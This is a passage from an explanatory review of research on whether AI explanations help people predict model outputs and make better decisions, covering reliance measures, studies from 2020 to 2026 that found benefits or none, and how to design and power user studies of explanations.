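The rise in confidence is much larger. Some of it may come from practice, because the explanations always came second, but practice should have helped accuracy too. Participants' comments suggest how an explanation can raise confidence without improving a prediction. One participant predicted an answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and switched to the wrong answer.

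### Why another study found a clear benefit

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's self-explanations help predict its answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, said whether the patient had heart disease, and explained why. Five language models then tried to predict what the first model would answer about another patient, who differed in one or two features such as age or cholesterol.

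Explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy for every model, by between 3.8 and 10.8 points. Mayne and colleagues also report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of the errors (9.6 / 27.5). This normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. On the same scale, the two-point gain in the January study would be about 5%. Part of the contrast between "11% to 37%" and "two points" therefore comes from the measure, but the January study's gain is still smaller on the same scale.

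The task probably accounts for some of the difference. If a model explains that it relied on a patient's age, a predictor can apply this directly to a similar patient of a different age. But the answer to a question about modified Oscars may depend on something the explanation never mentions. The benefit also varied between Mayne and colleagues' own tasks, from a normalised gain of 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, explanations made predictions about moral dilemmas worse.

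GPT-5.2, for example, was given a case in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The size of the gain also depended on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points on average, and the two stronger ones gained about 5 because they already did better without explanations. All five also tended to predict a change where there was none. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35% of cases without the explanation and 18% with it. Some of the benefit therefore came from correcting a tendency that people may not share.

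In the January study, Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and found average gains of 15 to 32 points. But these predictors could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one comparison, the explanations raised a predictor's accuracy from 33% to 56%, almost entirely because it answered more often. It attempted 66% of the questions instead of 39%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84% to 85%.

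The kind of explanation can also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested three smaller models on questions about Wikipedia passages, again with a language model as the predictor. Reasoning written before the answer raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards raised them by only 3 to 4. Naming the most influential sentence in the passage added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word made almost no difference. The advantage of reasoning written before the answer may be specific to this task, since neither Chen and colleagues nor the January study found a clear one.

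### Knowledge of the task or knowledge of the model

An explanation can improve predictions by teaching the predictor about the subject. One reasoning text in the Wikipedia study stated that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. This helped the predictor see that the model would not give a founding date for the Eastern office, but the same fact would help predict any careful reader's answer.

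Researchers can test whether an explanation's benefit is specific to the model that wrote it by swapping in another model's explanation. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama 3, and by 18.2 points on average when it was predicting the other two models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five model families, the substitutes kept roughly 88% to 95% of the benefit.

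Mayne and colleagues see the remaining difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent, but most of the benefit does not depend on it.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, warn that familiar tasks with tables of data, such as predicting income, are especially prone to this confusion, because a predictor that knows the subject can do well without learning anything specific about the model. They instead trained three players with different goals in a survival game. One player avoided attacking monsters, for example. General knowledge of the game would not reveal which player did what.

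Language models explained the players' choices, and another language model used each explanation to predict what the player would do in altered situations. Explanations from one system scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.90 for informativeness, but only 17% of the predictions based on them were correct. When the system first tested its claims by running the player in altered situations and removed those that failed, the figure rose to 46%. Kim and colleagues note that the test questions depend on the explanation, so an explanation that makes only simple claims may get easier questions. Chen and colleagues' precision score has the same limitation.

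### What a successful prediction shows

If people's predictions are clearly better than the baseline on items where the explanation does not give the answer away, this shows that the explanation contains usable information about the model's behaviour. This result is useful to anyone who needs to anticipate when a model will fail.

An explanation that helps people predict the model may still not describe its mechanism. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it adds by the schoolbook method would correctly predict its answer to any sum it gets right, even though the claim is wrong. Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs, so their test could not distinguish the schoolbook method from the real one on those sums. The explanation is unfaithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

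An explanation can also be accurate without helping people predict the model. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights describe it perfectly, but nobody could read them and predict its answers.

A good result also applies only to the kinds of change the researchers tested. In the David Silva example, follow-up questions about other footballers might never have revealed that the order of the options influenced the model's answer. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on an improper factor should therefore include inputs in which only that factor changes.

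## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

A doctor who has a model's diagnosis needs to decide whether to accept it, not predict it, so an explanation is useful to her if it leads to better decisions. To test whether explanations do this, researchers give people a task and an AI's answers, show explanations to only some of them, and compare everyone's final decisions with the correct ones.

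### Measures of reliance

A study of this kind can report several measures:

- **Accuracy alone.** The share of decisions people get right without the AI.
- **Accuracy with the AI.** The share they get right when they can see its answers.
- **Acceptance of right answers.** How often people go along with the AI when it is right.
- **Acceptance of wrong answers.** How often they go along with it when it is wrong.
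- **Complementary performance.** People with the AI are more accurate than people alone and also more accurate than the AI alone.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, so measuring it requires the acceptance rate for right answers and the rate for wrong answers. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will be 90% accurate but catch no errors.

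Explanations can improve a combined measure of appropriate reliance without helping people catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The combined measure rose by two to four points because people accepted more correct advice.

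*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses another measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose people accept 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If the AI gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, they accept 75 and 50, so false trust is 40%. If it gives 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, they accept 135 and 10, so false trust is about 7%. False trust differs even though people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates in both cases, so it can be compared only between groups that saw equally accurate answers.

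### When a person and an AI can beat both

Two theorems in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* state when complementary performance is possible. They assume that the chance of someone accepting an answer depends on how plausible its explanation is.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Whenever the person rejects the AI's answer, they use their own, which is 70% likely to be right on any item. Let h be the person's accuracy, a the AI's accuracy, r the acceptance rate for right answers and w the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Then

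accuracy together = a × r + h × (1 − a × r − (1 − a) × w)

The first term counts the right answers that the person accepts. The second counts all the answers they reject, which they replace with their own.

| Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 76.0% |
| 90% | 90% | 79.0% |
| 60% | 50% | 77.4% |
| 90% | 80% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 30% | 87.4% |

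The theorem mentioned earlier rules out complementary performance if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right. The top two rows show why. If people accept 60% of the AI's answers regardless of correctness, their accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 70%, or 76%. This is a weighted average of the AI's accuracy and their own, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. More convincing explanations could raise acceptance to 90% and accuracy to 79%, which is still below the AI's 80% alone.

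The other theorem's condition for success is that people accept right answers more often than wrong ones by a large enough margin. This requires explanations of right answers to be more plausible than explanations of wrong ones. In this example, someone who accepts 90% of right answers beats the AI if they accept fewer than about 83% of wrong ones. Someone who accepts only 60% of right answers has to accept fewer than about 31% of wrong ones, which is why the third row falls short.

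Real people differ from this example in ways that can help or hurt. Someone who knows which questions they are good at could reject the AI's answer mainly on those, and so do better than the AI without explanations. But people and the AI may fail on the same items. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research in which this overlap kept confidence scores from improving people's decisions, even though the scores helped them adjust their trust.

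### Guessing the AI's output and making the decision

Studies of real decisions are expensive, so researchers often use a proxy task, such as asking people to guess the AI's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from proxy tasks hold for real decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

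In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, with each kind of explanation shown for half of the questions. The rest saw the AI's answer alone or had no AI.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
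| Proxy task: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Results from the proxy task did not predict that the two kinds of explanation would differ in how well people caught errors, and people's preferences reversed between the tasks. Ratings in the real task did not predict the difference either. People preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and found them more helpful, but accepted 52% of the AI's wrong answers with them, compared with 37% when they saw similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

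They attribute this to the effort of thinking. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but they can make a decision while ignoring it. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making real decisions may have accepted the AI's answer without checking them. In a follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. This fits the idea that speaking made them pay more attention, but the follow-up was small, and the main experiments did not measure attention.

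Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers and 74% with its answers and explanations. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so this was not complementary performance, and someone who copied its answers would have done about as well. The study shows that a designer who chose between explanations by a proxy task or by users' preferences could pick the kind with which people catch fewer of the AI's errors. It covers only one task and a simulated AI, so it doesn't show that proxy tasks always mislead.

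### Acceptance without discrimination

A year later, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues, directly tested whether explanations lead to complementary performance. According to *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), by Pafla, Larson and Hancock, the study used explanations by human experts for multiple-choice questions and highlights for a classification task. Palod and colleagues report that the explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. In the example above, this would be like accepting 90% of everything instead of 60%. *Is That Clear?* (2026) still warns that explanations in human-AI decision-making can raise acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike without improving complementary performance.

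A wider review had a similar result. According to Pafla and colleagues, only nine of the hundreds of studies it searched met its criteria, such as measuring how well people did without the AI. Across those nine, adding explanations to the AI's answers did not significantly change people's accuracy in classification.

Pafla and colleagues tested 136 people on questions about short texts, with help from an AI that was right half the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between kinds of explanation, but people who trusted the AI less and were less satisfied with its explanations generally did better. Highlights from Integrated Gradients, the sensitivity-based method, were rated lowest for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who saw them had the highest scores. In this study, satisfaction with an explanation was a poor guide to whether it had helped. The researchers acknowledge that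 distrust is useful when half the AI's answers are wrong. The pattern might reverse with an AI that is nearly always right.

### Exam problems that people could not check

Palod and colleagues studied people who had little chance of checking the answers themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed them maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew the basics of these subjects but mostly could not solve problems this hard. Each saw eight problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

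There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer.

| Group | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
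| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| One-sided | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-sided | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Traces and one-sided explanations raised acceptance most. Acceptance rose from 57.3% of all answers to 64.5% with traces and 66.0% with one-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations left overall acceptance at 57.3%, but a larger share of the accepted answers were right, and false trust was lowest.

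The differences in false trust are too small to rank the explanations. The 40.9% for two-sided explanations is 45 wrong answers out of 110 accepted, and the 43.9% for one-sided explanations is 58 out of 132. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance from one sample to the next, is

√(0.409 × 0.591 / 110 + 0.439 × 0.561 / 132) ≈ 0.064

This is about 6 points, twice the observed 3-point difference. The calculation treats all judgements as independent, although each person made eight. The paper's 95% intervals, 32.2% to 50.3% and 35.8% to 52.5%, mostly overlap, and the paper reports no test of false trust.

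According to the paper's introduction, traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. The results contradict this, since the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. Half the answers were wrong, so accepting every answer would give 50%, and this group did barely better.

The evidence on how often people accepted wrong answers is better. Palod and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and between problems. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = .017). The odds of a correct judgement were 28% lower with the answer alone than with two-sided explanations (p = .032). Only these two of the twelve tests on accuracy and acceptance reached the 5% level, and they report no correction for multiple tests. The advantage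 of two-sided explanations is therefore promising but needs to be replicated.

All twelve tests use the two-sided group as the comparison. Showing that traces or one-sided explanations mislead people requires comparing them with the answer alone, which none of the tests does. In the raw rates, traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points over the answer alone and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people regardless of correctness. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, which is well within sampling error.

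Ratings were again a poor guide. Participants said that 83.0% of one-sided explanations helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of traces. But another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards from just the problem and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

### Law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a much larger benefit. They gave each of 80 university students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each question came with an answer from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten. One group saw only this answer. The other groups also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by human experts from Bansal and colleagues' study, or ChatGPT-5's stated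 probability for each option.

To measure how well people deal with errors, they use error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replace with the right one. This is stricter than counting rejections, because someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

| Group | Accepted right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
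| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points. Since the AI was right on 60% of the questions, 16 of those points came from people accepting more of its right answers (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from people correcting more of its wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Most of the gain came from greater agreement with the AI, but unlike in the earlier studies, people also caught more of its errors. They still left more than half of those errors uncorrected.

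This was the only group to beat the AI's own 60%. Complementary performance also requires beating people who work without the AI, and the study did not test any. Complementary performance still seems likely, because students working alone would have had to score at least 72.5% to rule it out, and students who saw the AI's answer scored 48.5% on the same questions.

The groups had only 20 people each, but the difference in accuracy is large enough to be convincing (p < .001). The result for error recovery is less certain. The rates amount to 38 of 80 errors corrected with the model's explanations and 22 of 80 without. The paper reports identical test results for error recovery and accuracy, so one may be a copying mistake.

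Cohen and colleagues did not find this benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 100 students were right 24.6% of the time without the AI and 53.5% to 60.5% with its answers, and no form of extra support made a significant difference. Error recovery was lowest with written explanations, at 16.2%, though the differences between groups could be due to chance.

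In a smaller experiment, 27 students saw the puzzle, then the AI's answer, then the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer, then rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers, also became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate.

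### Explanations with no basis

Spillner and colleagues tested whether invented explanations also raise acceptance of an AI's predictions, as they should if plausible text were enough to persuade people. For each of ten songs from the Eurovision Song Contest, 80 people heard 20 seconds of music, read the lyrics, and said whether the song had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI that was right only half the time, and could change their answers.

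Half of the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. ChatGPT wrote these explanations, with instructions to present a randomly chosen line of the lyrics as the main reason for the prediction. No model had used that line to make any prediction, so the explanations were entirely unfaithful.

Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. This difference is well within chance, so it is only weak evidence that explanations lowered acceptance. In both groups, people switched on average 8% of the times the AI disagreed with them. Before seeing the AI, the group that later got explanations took longer over their first answers and were right 70% of the time, compared with 63% for the other group.

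The study therefore shows only that these explanations did not noticeably raise acceptance. One reason may be that everyone committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. This order lets researchers measure people's accuracy without the AI, but Spillner and colleagues suspect it also made people cling to their first choice. People who see the AI's answer straight away might be easier to persuade.

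Most participants who commented on the explanations found them plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, even though the AI supposedly had only the artist, the country and the lyrics. One person noticed that the explanations were plausible individually but contradicted one another. Reported trust was slightly higher with explanations than without, though only 31 people completed that questionnaire. People can apparently report more trust in a system without acting on it.

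### Does checkability explain the difference?

One possible reason for these mixed results is that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer. Pafla and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that highlighting may show which features were relevant but usually doesn't let a decision-maker verify the recommendation. For example, knowing that a model relied on the word "superb" doesn't tell a reader whether a film review is positive. But a reader can check an argument about a logic question by testing each statement against the question.

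The law-school study fits this account well. Everything needed for the answer was on the page, and ChatGPT-5 was told to write one or two sentences about every option, so readers could compare the chosen option with the others. The exam study also fits, since participants mostly lacked the knowledge to check a solution, and the gains were smaller. In the Eurovision study, participants had little to check, because no line of the lyrics can prove that a song came first.

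The visual puzzles and the meals do not fit as easily. In the puzzles, all the information was on the screen too, but written explanations did not help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes and positions takes extra mental work. With the meals, people could have checked either kind of explanation against the photograph and noticed, for example, that the AI had mistaken apples for avocados. They caught more errors with the similar meals, so how easily people can check an explanation may matter as much as whether they can check it at all.

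People may also not bother to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that explanations with links to sources have reduced overreliance in some studies, although few people looked at the sources. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong answers when checking is more worthwhile for them. A study that pays for correct decisions, as the law-school and exam studies did, may therefore find more checking than would happen in everyday use.

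The exam study allows a rough test of whether checkability matters, because participants said how well they knew each problem. If it does, explanations should help most when people could partly follow the solution. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

| Group | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
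| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When people already knew the solution, no explanation helped more than the answer alone. As the account predicts, traces, one-sided explanations and two-sided explanations helped more with problems people might have solved than with those they could not. Summaries, however, helped more with problems people could not have solved. These results are weak support for the account at best, because the percentages are based on small numbers and people judged their own knowledge.

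Besides checkability, the studies differed in their models, participants and kinds of explanation, and Cohen and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the cause even between their own two tasks. The benefit may instead come from seeing more than one side. The law-school explanations discussed every option, and people in the exam study accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided explanations. A direct test would keep the questions and explanations the same and vary only whether people can see the text they need to check them. A second test could keep the text visible and vary whether the explanation covers the alternatives. Designing for checkability is sensible for now, but no study here has shown that it causes the benefit.

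### Better decisions from an unfaithful explanation

Even unfaithful explanations can lead to complementary performance. Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system from earlier highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and its user 70%. The user accepts 90% of the answers with highlighted content words but only 30% of those with highlighted punctuation, and answers the rest alone. Together they are right 87.4% of the time, better than either alone.

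A green light for right answers and a red one for wrong answers would help the user as much as the highlights. But the highlights would mislead a developer looking for a flaw in the model.

The example is extreme, since a system that knew when it was wrong could correct itself. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between plausibility and correctness will improve users' performance, whether or not the explanations are faithful. With ordinary written explanations, for example, a model may write muddled arguments more often when its answers are wrong. A reader who rejects those arguments will then make better decisions, even if none of the explanations describes how the model reached its answer.

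## Designing a user study and reading its result

Most research on explainable AI does not test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) identified 18,254 papers on the subject but confirmed human studies in only 128 of them (0.7%).

The researchers worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of academic literature. The first search found English-language papers and preprints, excluding reviews, whose title or abstract mentioned XAI or a phrase such as "interpretable machine learning". The second search kept only those that also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read the remaining 253 papers, found no human study in 109 of them, and judged another 16 off topic.

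The true share is probably higher, because the second search did not include the phrase "user study". Peters and Carman (2023) included it in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, and found 220 papers with user studies published by July 2022. Even if Suh and colleagues missed nine out of ten studies, though, the share would be only 7%. But the 18,254 papers include some that had little reason to test explanations on users, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries. Nauta and colleagues' figure of 22% covers only papers that introduced an explanation method, so it is a better guide to how often researchers test new methods on people.

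Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others asked people to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

### Participants and stakes

Participants should resemble the intended users, because what people already know affects what they can do with an explanation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations for parole decisions on 48 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Such a study can show how laypeople respond, but parole officials have training and legal duties that the participants probably lacked.

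Studies meant for laypeople can include participants who have worked with machine learning and may understand an importance score that would puzzle most people. Peters and Carman found 152 papers that presented their participants as lay users, and 107 of these gave no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background.

Participants also need a reason to try. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics by explaining the best moves, then tested them on new puzzles without help. In a pilot, people earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without a mistake, so after one mistake they had little reason to be careful. The researchers then made each mistake cost 20% of the puzzle's bonus.

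### What the control group sees

A control group without explanations should still see the AI's answers. Otherwise, the study measures the effect of the AI and its explanations together. Both groups should also expect the same help. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish research centre FCAI, describes an experiment in which people recognised letters better when they thought an AI was assisting them, even if they had heard that it was unreliable.

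Comparing people who get an explanation with a control group that gets no explanation cannot show whether people respond to the explanation's content or just to its presence. In a 1978 psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people using a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed with no reason given, 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

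Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the effect of placebo explanations on trust with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations, which described what the app calculated and how certain it was.

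Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people did in each of the other two groups. The median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with placebo explanations and 5 with real ones. The groups were very small, and a split as uneven as four against none would occur about 9% of the time even if explanations made no difference. The study gives a good reason to include a placebo group, but it doesn't reliably estimate the placebo's effect.

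*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), a larger study, found that placebo explanations can match real ones on satisfaction but not on learning. Its 189 participants had to learn the best age to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. A placebo explanation might state that filing at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The informative version added that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

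On a later test without help, people's answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after none. Errors were clearly smaller after informative explanations than after placebos (p = .0025), but it was unclear whether informative explanations were better than none (p = .073). Yet people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether it gave informative explanations or placebos.

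Another option is a random explanation, such as a real one written for a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this control with language models in place of human participants. But random explanations can themselves affect people's judgment. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A real explanation might therefore beat a random one only because the random one did harm. Including a group that sees no explanations helps to detect this.

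Apart from the explanations, the groups should have the same experience. In the chess study, the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared, so people without explanations could move sooner. Because the score depended partly on speed, this group had an advantage unrelated to what people learned from the explanations.

### How often the AI is wrong

An AI that is right 95% of the time makes about one error in 20 questions, so a study using it collects little evidence on whether people catch errors. For this reason, researchers sometimes make the AI less accurate. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), simple models could exceed 95% accuracy on the task, so the researchers limited the AI's training to bring its accuracy down to that of people, who were right a little under 70% of the time.

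More AI errors give a study more evidence, but people who notice that an AI is often wrong will probably check its answers more carefully. Acceptance rates from a study with a 70% accurate AI may not apply to one that is 95% accurate. The study reduced this problem by not telling people after each case whether they had been right. Keeping the realistic error rate and recruiting more people would be better still, but would cost more.

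### Comparing the same people or different people

Each participant sees only one condition in a between-person study and every condition in a within-person study. Within-person studies usually need fewer people, because differences in ability between participants no longer obscure the comparison. But if everyone sees the explanations last, practice or tiredness can look like an effect of the explanations. The parole study gave everyone three conditions (no AI, an AI, and an AI with explanations) and varied the order to balance out such effects.

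Varying the order doesn't erase what people have learned. Someone who has seen explanations for ten cases may look for the same features in the next ten without being prompted, which would make the explanations seem less useful than they are.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, analyse a similar problem in trials that randomly show or hide an algorithm's advice for each decision. They show that the estimated benefit is biased if people gradually come to rely more on the advice or to ignore it. A between-person study is safer when explanations are likely to teach people something.

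### Fixing the analysis in advance

The more outcomes a study measures, such as accuracy, speed, trust and confidence, the more likely it is that at least one will appear to improve by chance. Palod and colleagues ran twelve tests on accuracy and acceptance in their exam study. If explanations have no effect, twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹²). Researchers should therefore name one main outcome before they collect data.

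They should also decide in advance which responses to exclude. The chess researchers left out test puzzles that people did not finish, spent more than five minutes on, or made more than ten mistakes on. This cut the number of people in the test from 97 to 70. The group given no explanations and the group given informative ones each lost nearly a third of their members, while the placebo group lost about a fifth.

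The score also depended on mistakes and time, so the rule removed people for doing badly on the outcome itself, although the excluded attempts may well have been careless. Excluding people this way can create or hide a difference between groups. It is safer to exclude people for something that happens before they see any explanation, such as failing an attention check.

### How many people

Of the 220 papers that Peters and Carman reviewed, 88.2% gave no justification for their sample size. For a study that compares groups, the usual justification is a power analysis, which calculates how much data the study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none, and aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the given size if it exists.

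Suppose people make 60% of decisions correctly without explanations, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65%. The number of independent judgements they need in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many judgements.

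Judgements from the same person are not independent, since a capable or careful person tends to get more of them right. If each person gives m judgements with a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With eight judgements per person and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.1, or 1.7. The study now needs about 2,500 judgements per condition, from about 310 people.

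Each extra question put to the same person adds less information than the last. At a correlation of 0.1 between one person's judgements, eight judgements carry as much information as 4.7 independent ones, and 100 carry only as much as 9.2. This equivalent number stays below ten however many questions each person answers, so the study would always need at least 147 people per condition.

### How many items

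Even a study with thousands of people can mislead if it has only a few questions. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 25 points on two of ten questions, because they happen to mention a decisive detail, and make no difference on the other eight. The average gain is 5 points. Another ten questions might include four like those two, or none. The standard error from the choice of questions alone is a little over 3 points, however many people take part.

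Researchers should therefore sample questions as well as people, but each participant need not answer every question. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked volunteers to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Between them, the 2,452 volunteers judged 2,712 texts, and each volunteer judged 8.7 on average.

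The analysis has to account for variation among people and among items. A mixed-effects model can do this by estimating how much each varies. Shu and colleagues used one in a later experiment. An analysis that treats the items as fixed supports conclusions only about those items.

### Reading a null result

Suppose a study has 25 people per condition, each making eight judgements, and finds no significant difference. With the same correlation, the 200 judgements in each condition provide about as much information as 118 independent ones. If explanations raise accuracy from 60% to 65%, the study has only about a 12% chance of detecting the improvement. The rise would have to be around 17 percentage points for the study to have 80% power. The null result is therefore evidence against a very large benefit, but it provides almost no information about whether there is a moderate one.

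To show that explanations make no important difference, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller. In the Social Security study, that limit was half a point on a seven-point scale for satisfaction, and the test showed that satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for informative and placebo explanations (p = .048). For ratings of how much the explanations had helped, the study could establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

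A large study can also find no effect because the explanations gave people no information they could use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes estimating, before running a study, how much explanations could help. The paper applies this method to earlier experiments, including one in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative. The explanations in that experiment added almost nothing to what people could already work out, so the method would have predicted the disappointing result. A pilot without explanations can supply the data for such an estimate by showing what people get right on their own.

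### How far a result generalises

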